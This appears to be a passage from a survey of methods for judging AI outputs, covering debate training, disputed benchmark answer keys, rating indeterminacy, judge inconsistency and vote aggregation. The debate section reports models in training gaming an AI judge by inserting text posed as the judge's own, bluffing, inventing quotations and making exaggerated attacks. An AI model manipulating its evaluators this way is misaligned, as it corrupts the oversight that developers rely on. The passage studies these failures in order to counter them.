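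A developer can also look for gaps in a rubric before training starts. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes answers that satisfy every criterion but contain a serious fault, a second confirms the fault, and a third repairs the rubric. For example, if a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only the name of the city, an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. After up to seven rounds, the repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, up from 70.1%. Models trained with them did best in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of generating rubrics. This is the only one of these methods that deliberately searches for missing criteria, but it finds only the faults that the first model produces and the second confirms.

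### Adding an opponent

In all the methods so far, the judge has to find an answer's faults by itself. In debate, whose theoretical guarantees came up earlier, an opponent helps the judge find them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training on a model's judgments.

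The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout and could solve about two-thirds of the competition-style mathematics problems. The model in training, a version of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, started slightly below this level and soon overtook it. It solved each problem as Alice, then criticised the solution as Bob. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The true answers were used only to measure the results, except in one comparison run that trained on them directly.

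| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap between the judge alone and the true answers, or about 45%. Kenton and colleagues consider its stability more important than this modest gain. With the judge alone, accuracy fell after its peak while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less reliable. Alice's solutions began to include commentary presented as the judge's own, and the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With debate, the judge remained reliable for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak. This stability matters most for tasks without known answers, where a developer can't see that accuracy has peaked.

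Bob also learned to manipulate the judge. In early trials without a word limit, his critiques grew long and he won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues therefore penalised critiques above a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They think debate training will probably produce a critic who games the judge unless the rules restrict the players. Instructions to be honest made no lasting difference. One version of Bob's prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, but he got more reward for attacking them and eventually behaved as he did when told to attack.

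In a companion post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a highly motivated defence lawyer, who should argue as strongly as possible whatever the truth. Developers discard Bob after training and keep only Alice's first answer, so his dishonesty matters only if it spoils her training. But even with the limit, he used capital letters and demanded that the judge reject "catastrophic" flaws, which was not the advocacy Brown-Cohen and Kenton had hoped for. The limit may also stop him from fully explaining a subtle mistake.

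In a further experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length. Bob then often bluffed, for example by inventing quotations, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and brought her accuracy almost back to the level of debate with the normal judge. The extra turn had not helped with the normal judge. In another test, the researchers used the known answers to reward Bob for convincing the judge of the truth. He learned only slowly, though he could learn to recognise correct solutions himself, so the difficulty was persuading the judge.

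Debate also needs more training steps, because only about half of the training goes towards Alice's solutions and the researchers had to make each update smaller to keep the two roles stable.

The experiments covered only mathematics, where each problem has one agreed final answer. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive ones on subjective questions. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that future studies of such tasks could use a more powerful judge in place of the true answers. The results would be open to the same doubts as the panel's verdicts in medicine. If people hold different standards, debate could at best keep a judge reliable by the standard it was given.

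## Why competent people disagree, and what argument can settle

The debate training described above used mathematics problems, where an answer is either right or wrong. When two careful people disagree about an answer, one of them may be wrong, but they may also have understood the request differently or want different things from the answer. In those cases, it is less clear what arguing could achieve.

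Suppose two teachers look at the timetable that puts exams A and C in the first slot and B and D in the second. The first teacher approves it and the second rejects it. They could disagree for at least five reasons.

| Source of disagreement | Why the second teacher rejects the timetable | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater error | She misread the list and thinks that A and C clash | Show her the list, or ask again later without mentioning her first answer | Correct the verdict, and have a second person check |
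| Ambiguous request | The head asked for "a break between exams". She took this to mean an empty slot, and her colleague took it to mean an hour | Ask both teachers about each meaning separately; they agree on each | Ask the head which meaning was intended, and reword the request |
| Missing or conflicting evidence | Registration is still open, and she expects someone to sign up for both A and C | Ask both what they would say if someone did, and if nobody did; they agree on each | Get the evidence, and report the uncertainty until then |
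| Vague criteria | The rules forbid "overloading" students, and she thinks two exams in a day is too many | Ask about one exam a day and about five; they agree on these and differ only in between | Set a limit |
| Different values | She cares more about rest for students than about an early start to marking | Settle everything above and ask again; they still disagree, and do so on similar timetables | Vote, bargain, or give each group its own timetable |

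An ambiguous request has distinct, listable meanings, whereas a vague criterion is one whose exact limit nobody has set. Setting it is easy if both teachers would accept any sensible limit. But if one insists on a limit of one exam a day to protect tired students, and the other insists on three to keep the exam period short, they disagree about values, and any limit the head sets will overrule at least one of them.

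None of these tests is conclusive. Someone who always confuses two subject codes will keep giving the same wrong answer, so a stable answer doesn't rule out error. People may also agree after a discussion only because one of them gave in. And a dispute can have several sources, or none that is easy to find, as with much of the physicians' disagreement over HealthBench answers.

### Disputed answer keys

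Errors, ambiguity and conflicting evidence occur in technical fields, including in the answer keys that researchers use to measure AI systems. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,500 very difficult questions from experts in more than 100 subjects, and describes each solution as unambiguous and easy to verify.

In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for scientific research, used human reviewers and AI to compare the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam with published literature. It found about 29% of them incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's own reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. Published papers also contradict each other, so an answer that contradicts one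 isn't always wrong, and the 29% may include some questions on which the evidence conflicts.

A larger audit covered the whole exam. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, had outside experts examine each question and its answer, and had several models attempt it eight times. Their own experts then decided whether to keep it. If a question was flawed but repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections and the in-house experts chose or combined them. The results were:

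- 668 questions (27%) that they kept unchanged
- 1,143 questions (46%) that they revised
- 689 questions (28%) that they could not settle

In the revised group, Zhai and colleagues corrected wrong answers, faulty explanations, and problem statements that had several meanings or omitted a necessary condition. They put a question in the unsettled group if it depended on unusual assumptions, needed expertise the team lacked, or still divided the experts. The team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so some of the unsettled questions may have good answers.

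Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised exam than on the original, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose statement or answer had been wrong. This suggests that many good answers were marked wrong under the old key. However, models also helped check and repair the questions, so the new key may favour the answers models tend to give.

Physicists had a similar experience with a much smaller set of problems. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. They asked for numerical answers that would be hard to guess, so that they wouldn't have to rely on a language model to compare formulas. They at first thought that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had made mistakes on several problems, but when they consulted the specialists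 who had contributed these problems, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. After the specialists corrected these errors, Astra's answer to each of these problems was right, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

This is unusually good evidence of error in the key, because the specialists were correcting their own work and two independent calculations are unlikely to produce the same long number by accident. The set also contained two problems that did not fully specify which conventions to use, so Chandra and colleagues changed the key to allow each convention that the models had chosen. These problems now have several acceptable answers, although their authors intended only one.

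### Disagreement that survives care and good faith

The physicists could settle their disputes by redoing a calculation. The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that some disputes have no such procedure, even though the people involved argue sincerely and with good reasons. He imagined a championship without official judges or a scoring rule, in which each team has its own style of play, such as relying on speed or on spin. Each team's supporters say it plays the game best and deserves to be called the champion.

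According to Gallie, to call something art or a democracy is to praise it for a complex achievement whose parts people can rank differently. New circumstances can also change what counts as art or democracy. Gallie required that all sides trace their use of the concept back to a shared example, whose achievement each claims to continue. Otherwise, they might just be using one word for two different things. Reviewers who admire the same classic papers could disagree in this way about what makes a "good research paper" if one cares most about originality and another about careful experiments.

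In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls gave a broader explanation of why reasonable people who reason freely and conscientiously still reach different conclusions. His *burdens of judgment* include several of the sources in the table: evidence can be conflicting and complex, concepts can be vague, and people who agree on which considerations matter can weigh them differently. He added that people's life experience shapes how they assess evidence and weigh values, and that no society can make room for every value. He treated prejudice, self-interest and plain mistakes separately because the disagreements they cause are not reasonable in his sense.

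Rawls concluded that citizens of a free society will keep disagreeing about religion and morality, and should not use state power to impose one complete view of life on everyone. Gallie thought contested concepts were still worth arguing about, because a rival's reasons can improve one's own position and sometimes change it.

Neither philosopher gives a way to prove that a particular dispute is of this kind. Someone who is losing an argument about facts can always claim that the concept is contested. The tests in the table can therefore help even when a dispute seems clearly to be about values, because the people involved may turn out to have different facts in mind.

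### Debate about COVID-19 and climate claims

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI advisers could help people judge factual claims about COVID-19, a subject that divided them. The researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They used 121 claims that experts had already labelled true or false based on journal articles. One claim was that home-made cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks.

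Each judge gave a verdict, took part in three rounds of discussion and then gave a final verdict. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers and the judge could question both. In *consultancy*, the comparison condition, a single copy argued for an assigned answer, which was correct about half the time. There were 448 sessions of each type.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
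|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Final accuracy was about 10 percentage points higher with debate than with a single adviser. The difference was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, though the sceptics' difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.2). In the published version, which added claims about climate change, Rahman and colleagues report that debate outperformed a single adviser by 4% to 10% across the two topics.

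Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Its advantage over a single adviser was larger for mainstream judges because the adviser made them less accurate and sceptics more accurate. When the adviser argued against a correct first answer, mainstream judges kept that answer 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. The difference between the groups is uncertain, because a test of whether the effect of debate depended on prior beliefs was inconclusive (*p* = 0.13).

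Debate also made the judges' confidence more informative. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between a stated probability and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after a debate. After hearing a single adviser, they scored 0.335, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time.

The researchers then replaced the human judges with GPT-4o. They gave some copies a *persona*, a description of a participant's age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. After debates, the copies with personas were right 78.5% of the time if the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% if they didn't. Copies without a persona were right 69.8% of the time, about as often as the human judges.

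However, the personas did not bring GPT-4o's verdicts closer to those of the people it was imitating. After debates, the verdicts matched 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one, while random guessing would match 50%. A model playing a sceptic may therefore judge more accurately than the real sceptic but still poorly predict what that person would conclude.

All these claims had reference answers, and the study counted any other verdict as a mistake. That is reasonable for a claim about how well masks filter aerosols, but two people who both learn that surgical masks filter better may still disagree about whether the law should require masks. The two groups were also almost equally accurate before the discussions began, so their opposing beliefs had little effect on how well they judged these claims. The experiment therefore does not show whether debate can bring people to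 agree when their beliefs pull them towards different answers.

### Questions without a consensus

In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) studied questions on which people are likely to remain divided. Their No-Consensus Benchmark has about 900 questions from ten datasets, and each question has two opposing answers. Where the original data included many people's answers, they generally kept only questions on which at most 70% agreed.

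People disagree on the questions for different reasons. Whether one patient should undergo a paralysing procedure to save four others depends on values, and whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music is a matter of taste. "Are there parallel universes?" may have a correct answer that nobody has the evidence to establish. In another set of questions, people choose which of two events better explains how a very short story ends, when the story supports either.

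The five models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, two sizes of Llama 3.1, and Mistral 7B. Each worked in three roles and could decline to take sides in any of them.

- As an *answerer*, it could agree, disagree or call the question debatable.
- As a *judge*, it read a short argument for each answer, written by another copy of itself. It either picked the better argument or declared a tie, or else scored each argument separately from 0 to 10.
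- In a *debate*, two copies argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and a third picked a winner or declared a tie.

The models generally took sides least often when answering questions. When they compared two arguments, all five declared far fewer ties than their neutral answers would suggest. When they scored the arguments separately, they produced more ties on the short stories but fewer on controversial and subjective questions. Debate made nearly all the models less neutral on moral, controversial and subjective questions, although the Llama models became more neutral on the short stories.

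In a further test, Radharapu and colleagues varied which models debated and which one judged. How often a judge declared a tie depended mostly on which model was judging, and hardly changed when stronger or weaker models debated. This suggests the arguments had little influence on whether a judge treated a question as open. The judges also tended to favour saving the greatest number of lives in moral dilemmas, and to answer "no" when scientific results were mixed, as on whether cranberry juice prevents urinary infections.

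The instructions may explain part of the difference between roles. The answerers had to give their own view on the question, while the judges had to compare arguments for qualities such as accuracy, relevance and depth. A judge with no view on the question can still prefer the better-written argument. Ties are also hard to interpret. When the researchers replaced the arguments with a bare "yes" and "no", GPT-4o gave both very low scores, and the resulting tie made it look extremely neutral. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect may differ in current ones.

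Neutrality also may not always be best. The benchmark includes the question of whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures, and Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about whether such a question should count as open. When a question lacks evidence, a model should usually say what is known and how strongly the evidence points one way. On a question of taste, it has nothing comparable to report, though it can describe what different people prefer. A neutral answer would look the same in both cases, so a measure of neutrality can't distinguish them.

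### Looking for the crux

Debaters have to defend their assigned position, even after finding that it is wrong. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let them switch positions instead. Two strong models that have given different answers exchange their reasoning. In each round, each model identifies the *crux*, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends, then keeps its answer or adopts the other one. The models stop when they agree or after five rounds. A weaker model then reads the discussion and gives the final answer.

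The method borrows from human mediation. If the two teachers used it, they might find that their whole dispute depends on whether anyone takes both A and C. They could then check the list instead of arguing about the timetable.

The experiment used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, some from Humanity's Last Exam. On every question, two strong models, or *consultants*, disagreed and one of them was right. The consultants were paired as GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking.

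| How the final answer was reached | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Weak judge after a debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Weak judge after separate advice from each consultant | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Weak judge after disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better consultant alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

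Disagreement resolution was more accurate than debate in 10 of 12 comparisons. But overall it did slightly worse than always taking the better consultant's answer, which was Claude's in the first pair and Kimi's in the second. With GPT-4o and Claude, it also did worse than giving the judge separate advice from each. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, this pair's accuracy was about 38% with disagreement resolution and 57% with separate advice. The doubts about that exam's answer key apply to these figures too, though they affect every method compared.

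The consultants agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and the weak judge then adopted their shared answer almost every time. Since the final answer was right only 62.1% of the time, the consultants must have agreed on a wrong answer for more than a third of the questions, even though one of them had started with the right one. Jiang and colleagues call this an *agreement trap*. They also found that, although the weak judge did better with the consultants than with debate, more capable judges did slightly better with debate.

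The method assumes that both consultants are honestly looking for the truth, and every question had a reference answer. In a dispute about values, finding the crux could still be valuable. It might show, for example, that the staff and students accept the same facts and differ only over whether an early start to marking matters more than rest between exams. But models that agree 96% of the time might well reach a consensus here too, without bringing the staff and students any closer to agreement.

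### What the arguments changed

Argument succeeded most clearly on questions of fact. Debate raised human judges' accuracy on the COVID-19 claims from 63.2% to 70.1%, probably by exposing mistakes and showing the judges new evidence, though the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. In physics, a conflicting solution led specialists to find errors in their own work, without a staged debate. Disagreement resolution nearly always ended the disagreement, but it was far less reliable at reaching the correct answer.

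Ambiguous requests had simpler remedies than argument. Zhai and colleagues rewrote unclear questions, and Chandra and colleagues accepted more than one convention. No experiment here tested whether argument helps people agree where to draw the boundary of a vague criterion.

None of these studies showed that argument reduces disagreement about values either. The debates on no-consensus questions produced more verdicts in favour of one side, but the debaters and judges were all models, and a judge's verdict doesn't show that the losing side was persuaded. A better test would be to show the same debate to people with known, opposing values and ask them separately what is true and what should be done. If only their answers about what is true moved closer together, argument would have reduced their disagreement about facts but not about values.

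## Testing an automated judge when several ratings are acceptable

Before relying on a language model as a judge, developers usually compare its ratings with people's. They ask several people to rate each item, treat the most common rating as the correct one (the *gold label*) and count how often the judge gives the same rating.

This test assumes that each item has one correct rating. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study what happens when an item has more than one correct rating, which they call *rating indeterminacy*. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* presents an earlier version of the idea and attributes the indeterminacy to ambiguous instructions and vague criteria. Rating indeterminacy differs from ordinary disagreement because a single rater may think two ratings of an item are both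 reasonable.

### Forced choice and response sets

Suppose a school wants to filter toxic comments from its website, and one comment says, "Only an idiot would put two exams on the same day." It could be an insult to whoever wrote the timetable or just exasperation. Ten raters have to say whether it is toxic. Seven think that "yes" and "no" are both reasonable answers, two accept only "yes", and one accepts only "no".

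Most rating tasks use *forced choice*, where each rater must pick one answer. If the seven undecided raters all pick "no", 20% of the answers are "yes". If they all pick "yes", 90% are, even though the raters' opinions of the comment are the same.

The alternative is to ask each rater for a *response set*, which contains every rating they find acceptable. Nine raters then mark "yes" and eight mark "no", and raters who find both acceptable don't have to choose one.

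Forced choices don't determine the response sets. Suppose five of the seven undecided raters pick "no" and two pick "yes", so the totals are four "yes" and six "no". The totals would be the same if four raters accepted only "yes" and six accepted only "no", or if all ten accepted both. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the response sets can be recovered only if the task is *fully specified*, meaning that the instructions tell raters what to pick when several ratings seem correct. Here, the school could add the option "maybe" and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. It would then get seven "maybe", two "yes" and one "no", which shows how many raters have each response set.

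### What counts as agreement

Guerdan and colleagues divide a test of a judge into three choices: what to ask the raters, how to combine their answers, and how to compare the result with the judge's output. The table shows four combinations of these choices applied to the comment, which received four forced-choice ratings of "yes" and six of "no".

| Raters give | Combined by | Result | Typical measure of agreement |
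|---|---|---|---|
| One rating | Taking the most common | "No" | Hit rate, the share of items where the judge's label matches |
| One rating | Taking the share for each rating | "Yes" 40%, "no" 60% | KL divergence between the two sets of shares |
| A response set | Keeping ratings that at least half of raters accept | Both "yes" and "no" | Coverage, a measure for sets of ratings |
| A response set | Taking the share who accept each rating | "Yes" 90%, "no" 80% | Mean squared error |

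A developer can get the same kinds of data from a judge by asking it about each item many times. Suppose Judge A accepts "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 80% of the time, as the raters do, but picks "yes" whenever it accepts both. Judge B always accepts only "no". The gold label is "no", so Judge B is right and Judge A is wrong by hit rate. With response sets, the squared error between a judge's acceptance rates and the raters' is 0 for Judge A and 0.9² + 0.2² = 0.85 for Judge B.

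Guerdan and colleagues prefer response sets because these sets let the judge's users decide how to handle borderline items. A school that wants to be strict could remove any comment for which at least half of raters would accept the label "toxic", including this one. If the school had only the forced choices, it would see that 40% of raters chose "toxic" and keep the comment.

### How the choice of test changes the ranking

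The experiments tested eight commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. For each measure of agreement, the researchers took the judge that ranked highest and checked how well it performed at two practical tasks, deciding which outputs to block and estimating how many outputs have a certain property.

On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight judges and Mistral Small ranked seventh when they were evaluated with forced choice. When they were evaluated against response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. Guerdan and colleagues extended the final version of the paper to nine models and reported losses of up to 31%.

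In a task about the fluency of summaries, one forced-choice measure favoured GPT-3.5 Turbo, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet most accurately estimated how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, however, a forced-choice measure and the practical test picked the same judge.

The rankings change because judges differ in which rating they pick when more than one is acceptable. To measure this, Guerdan and colleagues estimated how often a judge that picks the negative rating would also accept the positive one. For fluency, the rate ranged from 10% to 53% across models. Among the school's raters, it is five out of six, or 83%, so the comment is an extreme case.

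However, the datasets contained only forced choices from people. The researchers therefore simulated people's response sets, using the range of tie-breaking behaviour they had found in the models. The 30% loss shows what could happen if people break ties as the models do, and real response sets might give a smaller or larger figure. Response-set measures also had a built-in advantage, because the researchers used response sets to define success in the practical uses. That definition is reasonable if the user should decide borderline cases, but someone who wants a judge to imitate people's forced choices wouldn't accept it.

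Guerdan and colleagues make four recommendations:

- Fully specify the task where possible, for example by adding "maybe" or "tie".
- Otherwise, collect response sets and compare the shares who accept each rating.
- If forced choices already exist, collect both kinds of answer for a small sample and use it to estimate the missing response sets. A sample of 100 items worked almost as well as complete data.
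- If only forced choices are available, use KL divergence, weighted by the human shares. It did nearly as well as response sets until about 20% to 30% of the people who picked the negative rating would also have accepted the positive one.

Marking every acceptable rating may take raters more effort than picking one. The method also applies only to a fixed list of ratings, so it doesn't cover a judge that scores factual accuracy from 1 to 100.

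### Open questions and similar answers

A yes-or-no rating has only three possible response sets, but a request for a metaphor has an enormous number of acceptable answers. A developer might try to learn the range of these answers by asking many models, but Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, suggest that this would reveal only a narrow part of it.

Their dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains about 26,000 real requests to chatbots that have no single right answer. The researchers gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each. They measured how similar the answers were using an *embedding*, which represents a text as a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings usually get a similarity close to 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's own answers to the same request exceeded 0.8. The average similarity between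 answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reproduced the main measurement with 15 newer models and got an average similarity of 0.805 within models, but they dispute what it means. The original paper compared within-model similarity with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.11, but any two relevant answers to the same request will be more similar than that. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect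 remains.

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. The answers appeared to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 of the original answers by what they compared time to. They found a river in 90.2%, weaving in 3.3%, and dozens of other rare comparisons. One dominant idea with many rare alternatives is arguably even less varied than two equal clusters. However, nobody has measured how often people would choose a river, which is one of the oldest metaphors for time.

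Embeddings also miss much of what makes answers different. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared embedding similarity with eight people's ratings of how similar the answers in 90 pairs were. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with their ratings of meaning, compared with 0.61 for a method that matched individual sentences. Embedding similarity did not correlate significantly with their ratings of form, such as length and use of lists. The paper also compared models released from 2024 to 2026 on 25 measures, including wording and formatting. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, but answers from different models became less alike on 14 of the 21 that changed significantly.

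Given these results, it is risky to infer which answers are acceptable from how common they are. For example, models rarely compare time to a thief, but that doesn't make a thief a worse metaphor for time than a river.

### Scoring answers of similar quality

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether automated scores match people's ratings of such answers. They had 25 people rate each of 750 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people compare the answers in each of 500 pairs. They compared the average human ratings with scores from six reward models, four language-model judges and 56 other language models, whose scores reflected the probability they assigned to each answer. The automated scores correlated substantially less with the human ratings among answers of similar quality, and among answers on which the raters disagreed.

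Some of this drop would happen with any imperfect judge. Suppose a judge's score is an answer's true quality plus a random error, and both have a standard deviation of one point. The correlation between score and quality is 0.71. Among answers whose quality varies only half as much, the same judge's correlation is 0.45, although its errors are no larger. Answers that divide raters are likely to have middling average ratings, so those averages can span a narrower range and lower the correlation in the same way. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes the related point that reliability statistics depend partly on which answers the judge scores.

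The lower correlations therefore don't show that judges make larger errors on these answers. But the errors matter more in training. If a reward model gives two equally good metaphors different scores, training will favour one of them, much as the reference matcher favoured one of the valid timetables.

### Judges that change their verdicts

Judges can also give different verdicts when asked to repeat the same comparison. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini 50 times which of two answers was better, for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common one. The two answers appeared in random order, which may have caused some of the changes. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero reduced the rates to 2.8% and 7.9%. On average, a majority vote required 11 trials to match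 the 50-trial verdict 95% of the time.

Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of good answers. When the judges scored each answer separately, the average gap was less than 0.4 points out of 10, so many of the verdicts may have been forced choices between answers the judge found equally good. A changing verdict can therefore be a sign that both ratings are acceptable. But it could also come from random error, and we can't tell which from the verdicts alone.

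Other experiments found even less consistency. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most reliable of three judges gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of items from MT-Bench, a test of conversation. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), Girrbach, Su and colleagues had 12 open models rate each answer ten times. Even the most consistent models gave their most common rating 70% to 80% of the time.

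Noise from repeated judging matters more when the models being compared have similar scores. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, this noise was small compared with the gap between the best and worst models, but about as large as the gap between neighbours in the ranking.

Girrbach and colleagues remove the noise by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If the judge assigns 60% to a rating of 4 and 40% to a 5, the score is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4 every time. This also breaks many of the ties that whole-number ratings produce.

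### Why a consistent judge can still be wrong

Asking a judge the same question repeatedly measures only how much its own answers vary. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate the alignment of models' answers, and 94% of Haiku's scores were identical across three runs. But Haiku's agreement with a second judge was only 0.627 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. At least one of the two judges must often have differed from whatever standard the researchers intended.

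In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Portuguese essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Each judge needed only one or two scores per essay to be reliable by the usual standard. But the harshest judge's average was 219 points below the most lenient one's. The judges' correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so this common measure did not reveal the difference. Averaging more scores from the harshest judge would have made its estimates more precise, but they would still have been too low.

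Developers can correct part of this error with essays that people have already scored. At a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed with human graders but failed with one harsh judge. After Sunkavalli adjusted the judge's scores using 100 human-scored essays, this share fell to 10%, but the judge now passed another 16% of essays that the human graders had failed. Developers also have to repeat the correction when the model changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored the essays an average of 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did.

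This correction needs a human standard, and a contested item has more than one. Suppose ten other raters consider the comment about the exams. Six accept only "yes" because the comment insults someone, and four accept only "no" because they think people should be free to criticise the school harshly. A judge that always answers "yes" is consistent and matches the gold label every time, but it is wrong by the standard of four raters. A panel with a different mix of people could reverse the gold label, as with the school's majority vote on the timetable.

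Making the judge less consistent would not help. A judge that answered "yes" 60% of the time would match the raters' shares, but whether the school removed a particular comment would depend on chance.

Response sets at least show whether raters disagree or accept both answers. Here 60% accept "yes" and 40% accept "no", which totals 100%, so nobody accepts both. In the original panel, the shares were 90% and 80%, so at least 70% accepted both. A judge could report such shares consistently, and the school would then know whether removing the comment would overrule four raters out of ten or only one.

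## Combining several standards into one verdict

A school that knows it would overrule four out of ten raters still has to decide whether to remove the comment. An *aggregation rule* combines several people's verdicts into one, and two reasonable rules can produce opposite decisions from the same verdicts.

Suppose the school consults three groups about the 24 valid timetables for its original exams. The staff want one slot free and this time don't mind which, so they accept the 6 timetables that use only two slots. The students want their exams spread out, so they accept the 18 that use all three. The parents want exam D kept out of slot 3, so they accept 16. Each group's standard is a set of acceptable timetables, so the school can count how many groups accept a given timetable.

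| Rule | Accepts a timetable if | Timetables accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | All three groups accept it | 0 |
| Majority | At least two groups accept it | 16 |
| Any one | At least one group accepts it | 24 |

A timetable can't use both two slots and three, so the staff and students never accept the same one, and no timetable passes under unanimity. Every valid timetable suits one of those two groups, so all of them pass under the any-one rule. Under majority rule, the parents therefore always have the deciding vote, and exactly the 16 timetables they accept will pass.

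Unanimity protects every group from an outcome it rejects, which matters most if the outcome could do serious harm. The any-one rule works well when each person can take the output they like, such as when choosing which of several essays to read. The school has to post one timetable for everybody, so neither rule helps it much.

### Majorities that contradict each other

For a single yes-or-no question, majority rule has a strong defence. List and Pettit, in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, cite Kenneth May's 1952 proof that majority voting is the only rule for two options that handles every combination of votes, counts all votes equally, favours neither option, and lets a single changed vote break a tie.

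The defence fails when several questions are logically connected. Suppose three graders assess a reply to the family of the man who hit his head. They agree that a reply is acceptable only if it is urgent enough and clear enough, but they apply the criteria differently.

| | Urgent enough? | Clear enough? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Grader 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Grader 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
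| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The reply passes each criterion by two votes to one, yet only one grader would pass it. Legal scholars call this the *doctrinal paradox*, because it can arise in a court with several judges. In the standard example, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Most judges can accept each point even though most find the defendant not liable.

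A reply can pass a majority vote on each of three criteria even though no grader accepts it overall. This happens when three graders each reject a different criterion. With ten graders and ten criteria, the same pattern gives every criterion 90% approval, and still no grader accepts the reply. High agreement on individual criteria therefore does not guarantee that graders agree with the combined verdict.

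List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, a companion paper with the same main title, proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem covers any group of at least two people who judge two independent claims, the claim that both are true, and the claim that they are not both true. Each person's judgments must be *complete* (they accept each claim or its negation), *consistent* and *deductively closed* (they accept whatever follows from what they accept). No rule can guarantee that the group's judgments also have these three properties if the rule meets three conditions:

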